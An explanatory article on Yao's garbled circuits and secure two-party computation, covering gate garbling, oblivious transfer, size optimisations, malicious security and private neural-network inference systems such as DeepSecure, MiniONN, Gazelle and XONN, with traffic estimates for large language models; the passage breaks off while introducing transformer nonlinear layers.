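# Yao's garbled circuits in private neural network inference and AI verification

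## How does Yao's protocol let two parties compute on secret inputs?

A garbled circuit is an encrypted computation that one party prepares and another runs. It lets two parties who do not trust each other compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the result, a task called secure two-party computation. The usual example is the millionaires' problem, posed by the computer scientist Andrew Yao in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without telling each other or anyone else how much money they have. Since 2017, researchers have used a client's data and a company's neural network as the two secret inputs.

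Yao never published the method named after him. Snyder, in *Yao’s Garbled Circuits*, traces it to a public talk that Yao gave on his 1986 paper about secure computation. Neither that paper nor his 1982 paper mentions garbling. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson first wrote the construction down in 1987, and the term "garbled circuit" dates from a 1990 paper by Donald Beaver, Micali and Phillip Rogaway. Lindell and Pinkas (2006) gave a full proof of security in *A Proof of Security of Yao’s Protocol for Two-Party Computation*. They knew of no earlier published proof, although a large literature already relied on the result.

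### Garbling one gate

The parties first agree on the function and write it as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates connected by wires. Each wire carries a bit, and each gate takes two bits and returns one. One party, the garbler, encrypts the circuit, and the other, the evaluator, runs it.

In a circuit with a single AND gate, the garbler's secret bit enters on wire a, the evaluator's on wire b, and the result leaves on wire c. For each wire, the garbler draws two random strings, usually of 128 bits, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1. These strings, called wire labels, are A₀ and A₁ for wire a, B₀ and B₁ for wire b, and C₀ and C₁ for wire c. Someone who sees only one of a wire's labels cannot tell which bit it stands for, because both labels are equally random.

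For each row of the gate's truth table, the garbler then encrypts the corresponding output label under that row's pair of input labels. In Snyder's version, the garbler computes a hash H of the two input labels and the gate's number g, then combines the hash with the output label by XOR. XOR (written ⊕) returns 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree.

| a | b | a AND b | Encrypted row |
|---|---|---|---|
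| 0 | 0 | 0 | H(A₀, B₀, g) ⊕ C₀ |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | H(A₀, B₁, g) ⊕ C₀ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | H(A₁, B₀, g) ⊕ C₀ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | H(A₁, B₁, g) ⊕ C₁ |

The garbler shuffles the four encrypted rows, so that their order gives nothing away, and sends them over.

Suppose the garbler's bit is 1 and the evaluator's is 0. The evaluator holds A₁ and B₀, computes H(A₁, B₀, g), and XORs it with the matching row to get C₀. Each of the other rows needs A₀ or B₁ or both, and the evaluator has neither. The evaluator could have predicted an output of 0 here, because AND with 0 always gives 0, but it cannot tell whether the label it received for the garbler's bit is A₀ or A₁.

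The garbler sends the evaluator A₁, the label for the garbler's bit. The evaluator also needs B₀, the label for its own bit, but asking for it by name would reveal that bit. If the garbler instead sent both B₀ and B₁, the evaluator could run the circuit on every input it liked. The two parties therefore use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of two messages and the sender does not learn which.

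Snyder describes a simple version of oblivious transfer. The evaluator generates one genuine pair of public and private keys, and a dummy string that looks like a public key but has no matching private key. If its bit is 0, it sends the genuine public key first and the dummy second. If its bit is 1, it reverses the order. The garbler encrypts label B₀ under the first key and B₁ under the second, and returns both. The evaluator can decrypt only the label for its bit, and the garbler cannot tell which key is genuine. This works if the evaluator is semi-honest, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. An evaluator that cheats could send two genuine keys and read both labels, so settings where cheating is possible need a stronger transfer protocol.

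### From one gate to a circuit

Since the output of a garbled gate is a label, it can serve as a key for the next gate. Snyder's example uses three gates to compute the OR of two bits, the AND of two others, and the XOR of the two results. The evaluator decrypts one row of the OR table and one row of the AND table, then uses the two resulting labels to decrypt one row of the XOR table. Larger circuits work the same way. For the final wires, the garbler provides a short decoding table that lists which label means 0 and which means 1. The evaluator uses it to read the answer, then sends the answer to the garbler. If the garbler should receive an output that the evaluator must not see, Lindell and Pinkas have the circuit encrypt that output under a key only the garbler knows, and the evaluator forwards the encrypted output.

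In the millionaires' problem, a circuit that compares two 32-bit fortunes needs 32 AND gates plus some XOR gates. The evaluator needs 32 oblivious transfers, one for each bit of its own fortune. The gates require no further transfers, however many there are.

A deeper circuit also doesn't require more rounds of messages. The garbler chose every label, so it can encrypt all the gates before the evaluator decrypts any of them, and the evaluator can then work through the whole circuit alone. *Pushing the Communication Barrier in Secure Computation using Lookup Tables* (2017) names Yao's protocol and the one Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proposed in 1987 as the two most prominent for semi-honest parties. In the 1987 protocol, the two parties hold random-looking shares of every bit and have to exchange messages for each AND gate. They can handle the gates in one layer together, but they must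 finish that layer before starting the next. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, a circuit a thousand AND layers deep would keep them waiting for 50 seconds, however fast their machines are.

### What each party learns

To say precisely that a party learns nothing more than its output, Lindell and Pinkas use the idea of a simulator. Let x be the garbler's input and y the evaluator's. The evaluator's view is everything it has in front of it during a run: its input, its random choices and all the messages it received. The protocol is private against the evaluator if some efficient algorithm S, which gets only y and the result f(x, y), can produce a fake view that no efficient test can tell from a real one:

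S(y, f(x, y)) ≈ view(x, y)

If a simulator can produce the whole transcript without knowing x, the transcript reveals nothing about x beyond what the result already reveals. A second simulator must be able to produce the garbler's transcript without knowing the evaluator's input.

Security against the garbler is easy to prove, because the garbler receives little besides the evaluator's messages in the oblivious transfers. For the evaluator, the usual simulator builds a fake garbled circuit in which all four rows of a gate encrypt the same output label, and it sets the decoding table so that the final label decodes to the correct answer. The evaluator has only one label per wire, so it can decrypt only one row per gate. To detect the fake, it would have to break the encryption on the other three rows.

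A party can still learn whatever its own input and the output reveal. In Snyder's example of multiplication, a party who knows its own factor and the product can divide to recover the other factor (unless its own is zero), and no protocol can prevent this. Both parties also know the circuit, so anything a party wants to hide, such as the weights of a neural network, must be an input.

A garbled circuit is safe for only one run, because the security argument depends on the evaluator holding one label per wire. If the garbler reuses the AND gate from the earlier example for a second run, in which its own bit is 0 and the evaluator's is 1, the evaluator ends up with A₀, A₁, B₀ and B₁. It can then open all four rows, where it finds one label three times and another once. The label that appears once must belong to the case where both bits are 1, which reveals the garbler's bit in both runs. A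 second computation therefore needs a freshly garbled circuit, and the garbler must send the same amount of data again. Cryptographers have designed reusable garbled circuits, but Liu, Wang and colleagues write in *Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate* that these rest on strong assumptions and save communication only when the circuit is astronomically large.

### The price of a gate

Garbling and evaluating a gate takes a few calls to a fast cipher, so speed is usually limited by the time needed to send the encrypted tables, which depends on their size. Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole?* tabulates how this size fell over three decades. In the table below, κ is the length of a label, and the last column assumes κ is 128 bits, or 16 bytes.

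| Technique | Year | AND gate | XOR gate | Bytes per AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook version | 1980s | 8κ | 8κ | 128 |
| Pointer bits | 1990 | 4κ | 4κ | 64 |
| Row reduction, four rows to three | 1999 | 3κ | 3κ | 48 |
| Free XOR | 2008 | 3κ | 0 | 48 |
| Row reduction, four rows to two | 2009 | 2κ | 2κ | 32 |
| Half gates | 2015 | 2κ | 0 | 32 |
| Three halves | 2021 | 1.5κ + 5 bits | 0 | about 25 |

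In the textbook version, the evaluator does not know which of the shuffled rows it can decrypt. It tries them in turn, two and a half on average, and each row needs extra length so that the evaluator can recognise a successful decryption. Beaver, Micali and Rogaway attached a random pointer bit to every label. The two pointer bits on a gate's inputs identify the row to open, so the rows no longer need the extra length. Row reduction shortens the table by one row. Instead of drawing the output label at random, the garbler chooses it so that the first encrypted row is all zeros and does not need to be sent.

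Free XOR, due to Kolesnikov and Schneider (2008), changed how people design circuits for garbling. The garbler picks one secret string Δ for the whole circuit and makes the two labels of every wire differ by exactly Δ, so that the label for bit a is A₀ ⊕ aΔ. XORing the labels on two wires then gives

(A₀ ⊕ aΔ) ⊕ (B₀ ⊕ bΔ) = (A₀ ⊕ B₀) ⊕ (a ⊕ b)Δ

If the garbler sets C₀ = A₀ ⊕ B₀, the XOR of the two input labels the evaluator holds is already the correct label for a XOR b. The evaluator computes it alone, and the garbler sends nothing for that gate. Once this technique was introduced, the computation and communication a circuit required were roughly proportional to its number of AND gates. The technique also makes reuse more dangerous, because an evaluator who learns both labels of any one wire can compute Δ, and from it the second label of every other wire it has reached.

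The two-row reduction of 2009 did not work together with free XOR, so designers had to choose between cheap ANDs and free XORs. Zahur, Rosulek and Evans (2015), in *Two Halves Make a Whole*, removed the choice by splitting each AND in two. Let r be a random bit known to the garbler. Then

a AND b = (a AND r) ⊕ (a AND (b ⊕ r))

The garbler knows r, and the evaluator may see b ⊕ r because r masks b. So in each half, one party knows one of the inputs in the clear, and that half needs only one 128-bit string. The XOR that joins the halves needs none, so each AND takes two strings, or 32 bytes.

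Zahur and colleagues also proved that no scheme in a class they called linear garbling, which included every practical technique at the time, could use fewer bits per AND gate than theirs. Rosulek and Roy got below this bound with a scheme outside that class. Their evaluator splits labels into halves and computes each half separately, using a few control bits that the garbler has randomised. The scheme uses 197 bits per AND gate at the usual label length, a saving of 23 per cent, but needs up to 50 per cent more hash calls.

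That may be close to the smallest size this style of garbling can reach. In *Can We Beat Three Halves Lower Bound?*, Baek and Kim define a wider class of schemes that includes Rosulek and Roy's and prove that, with free XOR, 1.5κ is the minimum within it. A 2024 proposal by Ashur, Hazay and Satish seemed to need only 4/3κ, but Kim (2024) showed that it leaks information about the private inputs.

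Other mathematics can make garbled circuits much smaller. Liu and colleagues reached one bit per gate in 2025 by having the evaluator assemble the tables from ciphertexts whose security rests on lattice problems. Ishai, Li and Lin (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Succinct Garbling from Homomorphic Secret Sharing*, extended the idea to other assumptions. They estimate that, for circuits of a few million gates, the garbled circuit can be a hundred times smaller than with Yao-style garbling, though garbling and evaluation are much slower. The fastest scheme in *BitGC Made (More) Efficient*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), sends 5 bits per AND gate and nothing for XOR. It shrinks the circuit for one AES-128 encryption, which scrambles a single 16-byte block, to 4 KB, but generating those 4 KB takes two minutes on one processor core. Half gates would need something like 200 KB for the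 same circuit, which an ordinary connection carries in well under a second. The smaller circuits therefore make sense where many people must store or download the same one, and much less sense for two parties with a decent connection.

Li and Song (2026), in *Breaking the Ω(|C|κ) Barrier on Garbled Circuit Size*, have since reduced the theoretical size of garbled circuits built on an idealised hash function. Earlier schemes of this kind needed a number of bits proportional to |C|(log T + κ), where |C| is the number of gates, T is the number of hash queries an attacker can make, and κ is now a separate parameter for the permitted statistical error. The size of their scheme grows as |C| log T plus a term that depends on the circuit's depth. This result concerns growth rates, and the practical figure for working systems is still 25 to 32 bytes per AND gate.

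### The price of arithmetic

Ordinary programs add and multiply numbers, and a Boolean circuit has to do this bit by bit. To add two bits a and b and a carry c, a full adder computes the sum bit a ⊕ b ⊕ c and the new carry c ⊕ ((a ⊕ c) AND (b ⊕ c)). With free XOR, only the AND gate needs a garbled table. A 32-bit addition therefore needs 32 garbled AND gates, which take 1,024 bytes with half gates and 788 with the Rosulek and Roy scheme. Kolesnikov and Schneider had already reported that free XOR improved integer addition by a factor of up to two.

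Multiplication takes many more AND gates. Heath's *Efficient Arithmetic in Garbled Circuits* estimates that the schoolbook method for k-bit numbers needs about 1.5k² labels of material under the Rosulek and Roy scheme, which implies k² AND gates, or 1,024 for 32 bits. A hand count gives the same total. If the circuit keeps only the lowest 32 bits of the product, the partial products take 32 + 31 + … + 1 = 528 ANDs, and adding them up takes 31 + 30 + … + 1 = 496 more.

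| Operation | AND gates | Half gates | Three halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit addition | 32 | 1,024 bytes | 788 bytes |
| 32-bit multiplication, low 32 bits | 1,024 | 32,768 bytes | 25,216 bytes |

The full 64-bit product takes about twice as much. So a multiplication that a processor finishes in about a nanosecond requires sending some 33 KB, and a million of them, which is not many for a neural network, would require 33 GB. Heath's construction garbles arithmetic more directly and multiplies short k-bit integers using 4k − 1 labels. For 8-bit numbers this is 496 bytes, against roughly 1,500 for the schoolbook circuit. The construction suits short integers best, and Heath acknowledges that the version for long ones has high overhead.

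### Parties who cheat

The protocol as described protects against semi-honest parties, but not against malicious ones, which may deviate from it in any way. For instance, a malicious garbler could garble a different circuit that outputs the evaluator's secret input, then learn that input when the evaluator reports the result. The evaluator wouldn't notice the switch because it sees only random-looking rows.

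One remedy, known since 1987, is for each party to attach to every message a proof that it followed the rules. In 2007 Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, judged this impractical because it required general-purpose proofs, and used cut-and-choose instead. The garbler prepares many garbled copies of the same circuit. The evaluator picks some at random, has the garbler reveal their secrets, and checks that they were built correctly. It then evaluates the rest and takes the majority answer. A cheating garbler succeeds only if it corrupts most of the unopened copies and none of the opened ones. The odds of this shrink exponentially as the number of copies grows, but more copies also require more computation and communication.

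Authenticated garbling avoids the copies. The two parties jointly produce one garbled circuit so that the garbler does not know which row the evaluator will open, and authentication tags let the evaluator detect an altered row. The garbler can still make the computation fail, but it learns nothing from where the failure occurs. *Actively Secure Half Gates with Minimum Overhead* (2025) reduces the one-way traffic to 2κ + 5 bits per AND gate, which is 261 bits compared with 256 for semi-honest half gates.

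Malicious security does not, however, show that a party's input is the true one. Its definitions compare a protocol with an imaginary trusted referee who takes an input from each side, computes the function and returns the result, and a party can lie to the referee too. Snyder counts deceptive inputs among the things a malicious party may try, and he requires only that a correct protocol give the same answer as the unprotected function would on the same inputs. If a millionaire enters a false fortune, the protocol will correctly compare the false figure. A developer under audit could likewise enter weights other than the ones it deploys.

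### Other tools for computing on secrets

Additive secret sharing splits a number into two random-looking parts that sum to it, one for each party. It makes arithmetic far more efficient than garbling does, but the parties must exchange messages at every layer of multiplications. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data, so one party can do all the work alone and the traffic need not grow with the circuit, but it takes much more processor time than garbling. A commitment is a short string that binds a party to a value, such as a set of weights, without revealing it. Unlike a garbled circuit, it computes nothing. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Unlike in garbling, the secrets normally all belong to one party, who makes the proof. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part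 of a processor that hides the data inside it and can attest which code it runs. It is much faster than garbling, but both parties must trust the chip and its manufacturer.

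## How have private inference systems used garbled circuits?

Private inference means running a trained model on a client's input while hiding the input from the server, the weights from the client, or both. *GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal images. If the hospital published the network, it could no longer charge for it, and the weights might reveal information about the patients in the training data. If users uploaded their images instead, they would have to trust the hospital with them, and the hospital might not want the legal liability. With secure two-party computation, the user's image and the hospital's weights both stay secret, and only the user learns the diagnosis.

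Image networks of this kind alternate between linear and nonlinear layers. The linear layers are either fully connected, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, or convolutional, where a small filter of weights slides across the image and produces a weighted sum at each position. The nonlinear layers are mostly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small group.

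Designers have to decide whether to garble the whole network or only its nonlinear layers, which need far fewer gates. One common benchmark network recognises handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images from the MNIST dataset, using one convolutional and two fully connected layers. It performs 106,625 multiplications and 945 ReLUs. *DeepSecure* (Rouhani, Riazi and Koushanfar, 2017) uses 16-bit circuits in which a multiplication takes 212 gates that need a garbled table, an addition takes 16 and a ReLU takes 15. The whole network needs 24.7 million such gates, of which the ReLUs account for about 14,000, or less than 0.1%.

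### Garbling the whole network

DeepSecure runs the whole neural network as a garbled circuit. The client garbles the circuit. The server obtains the labels for its weights by oblivious transfer, evaluates the circuit, and returns the output labels, which only the client can decode. As with any garbled circuit, adding layers to the network doesn't add rounds of communication.

With half gates, the tables for one digit total 791 MB. Rouhani and colleagues report a total time of 9.67 seconds on an Intel Core i7-2600 processor, of which computation took 1.98 seconds. These figures imply a connection of about 650 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, sending the tables alone would take more than a minute. For a larger network that recognises human activities from motion sensors, one prediction took 18 minutes and used 90 GB.

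To reduce this overhead, the server can shrink the network beforehand. It can reduce its training data to fewer dimensions that capture most of the variation, retrain the network on the reduced data, and publish the matrix that converts an input. The client applies this matrix to its own data before garbling. The server can also prune the network by deleting connections with small weights and retraining the rest to recover the lost accuracy. With no loss of accuracy, the digit network shrank ninefold and then needed 88 MB and 1.08 seconds, while the sensor network shrank 120-fold and needed about 1 GB and 13 seconds.

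Pruning reveals some information, because the client must know which connections remain in order to garble the circuit. Rouhani and colleagues argue that this map reveals nothing about the private parameters. That seems too strong, since the client learns that the weight of each deleted connection is zero. They do let the server skip pruning, but the two parties must then run the full, unpruned circuit.

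The main alternative at the time was CryptoNets, a Microsoft system that uses only homomorphic encryption. Rouhani and colleagues reported that it took 570 seconds to process one image, but could process thousands of images from the same client in the same time. They calculated that DeepSecure was faster for batches of up to about 2,600 images. That number matches DeepSecure's computation time of 0.22 seconds per image after shrinking, which excludes transmission. Including transmission lowers the threshold to about 530 images.

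### MiniONN: preparing the linear layers in advance

Garbling a whole network scales badly. *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour images of things such as cars and birds. The network needs about 61 million multiplications per image. With DeepSecure's circuits, the garbled tables for one image would total roughly 446 GB.

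MiniONN avoids this by garbling only the nonlinear layers. For the linear layers it uses additive secret sharing. Most of the work takes place in an offline phase, before the client has an image to classify. Let w be a row of the server's weights. The server encrypts w with homomorphic encryption and sends it to the client. The client picks a random vector r, multiplies the encrypted weights by it, subtracts a random amount, and returns the result. After the server decrypts this, it holds a number u and the client holds a number v, with

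u + v = w·r

Neither party has learned the other's secret. When the client later has an input x, it sends the server x − r, which looks random. The server computes w·(x − r) + b + u, where b is the layer's bias, a constant added to the sum. The client's share is v, which it already has. The two shares add up to the layer's true output:

w·(x − r) + b + u + v = w·x + b

The online phase of a linear layer therefore costs about as much as ordinary, unprotected arithmetic.

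A small garbled circuit then computes each ReLU. It adds the two shares to recover the true value y, computes max(0, y), and subtracts a new random number r′ that the client chose offline for the next layer. The server receives max(0, y) − r′, the input it needs for the next linear layer. Max pooling works the same way, with a circuit that compares several values.

MiniONN needs no change to how a network is trained. Liu and colleagues approximate smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, with straight-line pieces. They tested this on a small language model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. With more than 12 pieces, the model's prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, rose only from 4.74 to 4.76. One prediction took 18 seconds and 561 MB.

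For the image networks, the garbled nonlinear layers accounted for most of the online time and traffic. Liu and colleagues found that reducing the number of ReLUs in a digit-recognition network to a quarter cut time and traffic to about a quarter, while accuracy fell only from 99.31 to 98.42 per cent.

### Gazelle: one layer, step by step

Gazelle also garbles only the nonlinear layers, but it applies homomorphic encryption directly to the client's data during the online phase. Its encryption scheme packs 2,048 numbers into one 32 KB ciphertext and processes them together. The server holds its weights unencrypted, so it only multiplies encrypted numbers by unencrypted ones, which takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

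The slow operation is rotation, which moves numbers between positions in the ciphertext so that the server can add them up. A rotation takes 268 microseconds, compared with 10 for a multiplication. To multiply an encrypted vector of 1,024 numbers by a matrix with 128 rows, the obvious method needs 1,280 rotations and takes 880 milliseconds. Juvekar and colleagues rearranged the weights to need 67 rotations, which cut the time to 16 milliseconds.

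In a toy example with one convolution followed by one ReLU, the client holds an image that is a row of three pixels, 5, 3 and 10, and the server holds the filter (2, −1). The convolution gives 2·5 − 3 = 7 at the first position and 2·3 − 10 = −4 at the second. All arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so −4 appears as 97.

| After this step | Client holds | Server holds |
|---|---|---|
| Client encrypts the image and sends it | 5, 3, 10 and the decryption key | Encrypted (5, 3, 10) |
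| Server applies the filter | The decryption key | Encrypted (7, −4) |
| Server adds a random mask (20, 60), and client decrypts | Shares 27, 56 | Shares 81, 41 |
| Both run the garbled ReLU | Shares 58, 68 | Shares 50, 33 |
| Client encrypts its shares, and server adds its own | The decryption key | Encrypted (7, 0) |

In the third row, the client decrypts 7 + 20 = 27 and −4 + 60 = 56. It learns nothing about the true values, 7 and −4, because it does not know the mask. The server's shares are the negatives of the mask values, −20 and −60, which are 81 and 41 modulo 101. Each pair of shares adds up to the true value modulo 101, since 27 + 81 = 108, which is 7, and 56 + 41 = 97, which is −4.

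The garbled circuit takes these shares and two new random numbers from the server, 50 and 33. It combines the shares to get 7 and −4, then applies the ReLU to get 7 and 0. It subtracts the server's new numbers from these and gives the client the results, 58 and 68. In the last step, the server gets an encryption of (7, 0), which it cannot read but can use in the next convolution.

Every operation on a ciphertext adds a little noise, and too much noise makes decryption fail. The client encrypts afresh after each nonlinear layer, which keeps noise from building up across layers and lets the scheme use small ciphertexts that are fast to compute on.

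A garbled ReLU in Gazelle takes about 7 KB of traffic, of which 5.4 KB is sent offline. At 32 bytes per gate, the offline part corresponds to around 170 AND gates, compared with 15 for a ReLU in DeepSecure. Most of the circuit joins the shares and splits them again. Using shares is still worthwhile because it removes every multiplication from the garbled circuit.

### How the three systems compare

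| Network | System | Offline | Online | Total time | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | DeepSecure, before shrinking | no split | no split | 9.67 s | 791 MB |
| | Gazelle | 0.15 s | 0.05 s | 0.20 s | 8 MB |
| MNIST, 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | MiniONN | 3.58 s | 5.74 s | 9.32 s | 658 MB |
| | Gazelle | 0.48 s | 0.33 s | 0.81 s | 70 MB |
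| CIFAR-10, 7 convolutional and 1 fully connected layer | MiniONN | 472 s | 72 s | 544 s | 9,272 MB |
| | Gazelle | 9.34 s | 3.56 s | 12.9 s | 1,236 MB |

Figures are comparable only between systems that ran the same neural network. The traffic figures are the most reliable because they hardly depend on the machine. The times come from different hardware. MiniONN ran on two Core i5 desktops, and Gazelle ran on Amazon cloud machines with four threads on a Xeon processor. Both had fast connections. Hardware might explain a twofold difference in speed, but not the 42-fold gap on CIFAR-10.

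The online figures can also be misleading. Doing work offline shortens the client's wait, but the parties must still garble a new circuit for every image, so the total offline and online work limits how many images a busy server can process.

Gazelle's times also need a correction, because the code that Juvekar and colleagues timed left out a protection for the server's weights that is part of Gazelle's design. The noise in a ciphertext that the server has computed on can reveal information about the weights, and the usual remedy is to add much larger noise. Riazi, Samragh and colleagues (2019), in *XONN*, estimate that adding this noise would raise the CIFAR-10 time from 12.9 seconds to between 15.5 and 16.3 seconds. The increase hardly changes the comparison with MiniONN, but it matters in comparisons with systems whose times are closer to Gazelle's.

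### Networks that suit garbling

XONN returned to garbling the whole network, but simplified multiplication by using a binary neural network, in which every weight and intermediate value is +1 or −1. If 1 stands for +1 and 0 for −1, multiplication becomes XNOR, the opposite of XOR. Like XOR, it needs no garbled table. To multiply two lists of n values and add up the products, the circuit applies XNOR to each pair, counts the ones, and computes 2p − n, where p is the count. Only the counting needs AND gates. For example, (+1, −1, +1, +1) and (+1, +1, −1, +1) agree in two places out of four, so the result is 2·2 − 4 = 0.

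The other layers also become simpler. The network keeps only the sign of each number instead of applying ReLU, and max pooling becomes a logical OR. The first layer works differently because the client's pixels are not binary. For each pixel x, the client offers masked versions of x and −x by oblivious transfer, and the server picks one according to its weight.

Binary networks tend to be less accurate. Riazi and colleagues compensate by making each layer wider before training, then removing the parts that contribute least. On the larger MNIST network, XONN matched Gazelle's listed accuracy of 99 per cent in 0.15 seconds with 32 MB of traffic. On CIFAR-10 it took 5.79 seconds, well under half of Gazelle's time, but it used a different network and 2.6 GB of traffic, about twice as much as Gazelle. At 100 megabits per second, XONN's traffic would take over 200 seconds and Gazelle's about 100,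 so Gazelle would probably be faster. Samragh, Hussain and colleagues later developed lightweight protocols specifically for binary networks in *On the Application of Binary Neural Networks in Oblivious Inference* (2021).

Arithmetic garbling changes the circuit instead of the network. Each wire carries a number modulo a small prime, and its labels follow the same pattern as in free XOR, with A₀ + aΔ as the label for the value a. Adding the labels on two wires gives a valid label for the sum, so addition needs no garbled table. To represent a larger number, the circuit uses its remainders after division by several small primes. With the primes 3, 5 and 7, the number 17 becomes (2, 2, 3) and 20 becomes (2, 0, 6). Adding the remainders modulo their respective primes gives (1, 2, 2), which represents 37.

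Multiplying by a constant that the evaluator knows also needs no tables, while multiplying by a secret weight needs only small ones. The ReLU is harder, because a number's sign cannot be read directly from its remainders. Ball, Carmer and colleagues (2019), in *Garbled Neural Networks are Practical*, optimised such functions and found their approach up to 100 times more efficient than straightforward Boolean garbling, depending on the network.

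*Dash* (2023) builds on this work with a GPU implementation and an efficient way to scale numbers down while they are in remainder form. Networks need this scaling because numbers grow with each multiplication and would otherwise exceed the range the primes can represent. As a result, Dash can garble larger networks with better accuracy than earlier arithmetic garbling. It needs one round of communication per prediction, whatever the network's depth.

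### Systems that garble less

Other designers kept the split between linear and nonlinear layers and tried to reduce the overhead of the ReLUs. *CryptoNAS* (2020) limits the number of ReLUs and searches for the most accurate network within that limit. Accurate networks often have skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer, but MiniONN did not support them. *CryptoNAS* adds support by having the client combine its random shares for the two layers during the offline phase. *NASS* (2020) also searches for network designs that run faster, but under Gazelle's protocol.

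DELPHI, published in 2020 by Pratyush Mishra, Ryan Lehmkuhl and colleagues, combines ideas from MiniONN and Gazelle. Like MiniONN, it uses homomorphic encryption only in the offline phase, so the server handles linear layers online with ordinary arithmetic. It also replaces some ReLUs with quadratic functions, which the parties can compute on their shares without a garbled circuit. Replacing too many would reduce accuracy, so an automated planner chooses which ReLUs to keep.

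CrypTFlow2, also from 2020, does not use garbled circuits. To apply a ReLU to a shared number, the parties need to know whether the sum of their shares is negative. They can find out by comparing two private numbers, which is Yao's millionaires' problem again. Deevashwer Rathee and colleagues solve it by cutting the numbers into short blocks, comparing the blocks by oblivious transfer, and combining the results in a tree. This takes several rounds of messages but sends far less data than a garbled circuit. Rathee and colleagues used this method to run ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network much larger than those in the earlier two-party systems.

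### What remains visible

All these systems let the client see the prediction, which reveals some information about the model. Liu and colleagues note that a client can query the service repeatedly and train a near-equivalent model on the answers, or try to infer what was in the training data. Encryption cannot prevent this, because the client is entitled to the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting how many queries each client may make, which slows the leak. Riazi and colleagues propose adding a layer at the end of the network to hinder such attacks.

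The client also learns much of the architecture. MiniONN discloses the number of layers, the sizes of the weight matrices and the operations in each layer. Liu and colleagues consider this acceptable, since companies often publish such details while keeping the weights secret. Gazelle hides more, including the filter sizes and which linear layers are convolutional, but the client still sees the number of layers and the size of each. The server can disguise these with padding, though this requires extra computation. The server learns the size of the client's image.

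DeepSecure, MiniONN and Gazelle all assume semi-honest parties, and a client that departs from such a protocol may be able to learn the server's weights. Riazi and colleagues note that XONN, as a pure garbled-circuit system, can use standard cut-and-choose methods against malicious parties, though these add overhead. In 2019 they knew of no practical equivalent for systems that mix several techniques. Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues introduced one, Muse, in 2021. It protects the server's weights from a malicious client but still assumes a semi-honest server. SIMC, a 2022 system by Nishanth Chandran and colleagues, gives the same protection with less overhead. *Dash* claims security against malicious attackers for its purely garbled design.

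## What does private inference cost on large language models?

Large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model uses nearly every weight in one multiplication, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 7 billion multiplications. Suppose two parties garbled the whole model, as DeepSecure does with small networks. A rough estimate of the traffic allows 1,000 AND gates for each 32-bit multiplication and 32 bytes for each gate:

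7 billion × 1,000 × 32 bytes ≈ 220 terabytes per token

Sending 220 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 50 hours. Each token in the user's prompt and in the answer would need a freshly garbled circuit of that size. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take almost six years, not counting the prompt.

Lower precision makes the circuit smaller, because multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer gates. The figures below are also estimates, and they exclude the nonlinear layers.

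| Precision | AND gates per multiplication and addition | Traffic per token | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | about 1,000 | 220 TB | 50 hours |
| 16 bits, with DeepSecure's circuits | 228 | 51 TB | 11 hours |
| 8 bits, with a 32-bit running total | 152 | 34 TB | 8 hours |
| 1 bit, as in XONN | about 1 | 0.22 TB | 3 minutes |

The 8-bit row is close to the 16-bit row because the 8-bit circuit keeps the whole product (120 gates) and adds it to a longer total (32 gates), while DeepSecure's circuits keep only 16 bits. The last row applies only to binary networks like XONN's, which tend to be less accurate.

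On a tiny network, garbling everything can still be faster than using fully homomorphic encryption. In *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques*, Cheerla, Ben Othmane and Morozov (2025) ran the same two-layer network, with three inputs, under both methods.

| | Garbled circuit | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown against unprotected inference | 161 times | over 20,000 times |
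| Traffic | 3.76 MiB | 151.5 MiB |
| Rounds of communication | 7 | 1 |
| Peak memory, server | 11 MB | 1,054 MB |

Both parties ran on one machine, so the times include almost no network delay. The gap in speed comes mostly from the setup for homomorphic encryption. Creating the keys and completing the rest of the setup took about 4.8 seconds, after which each layer added only about 0.02 seconds, so the two methods would take about the same time if the client kept its keys. Later predictions under homomorphic encryption need about 1 MiB of traffic each, while garbling needs a new circuit every time. By these figures, garbling's total traffic exceeds that of homomorphic encryption after about 55 predictions.

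### The layers that hybrids leave over

Hybrid designs such as Gazelle's take the weight multiplications out of the garbled circuit, which removes almost all of the 220 terabytes. The nonlinear layers remain, and in a transformer they are harder than ReLU, which needs only a comparison. Softmax turns a list of attention scores, which measure how relevant each earlier token is, into weights that sum to one:

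softmax(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, multiplies its input x by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers from each number and divides the result by the list's standard deviation, which requires an inverse square root.

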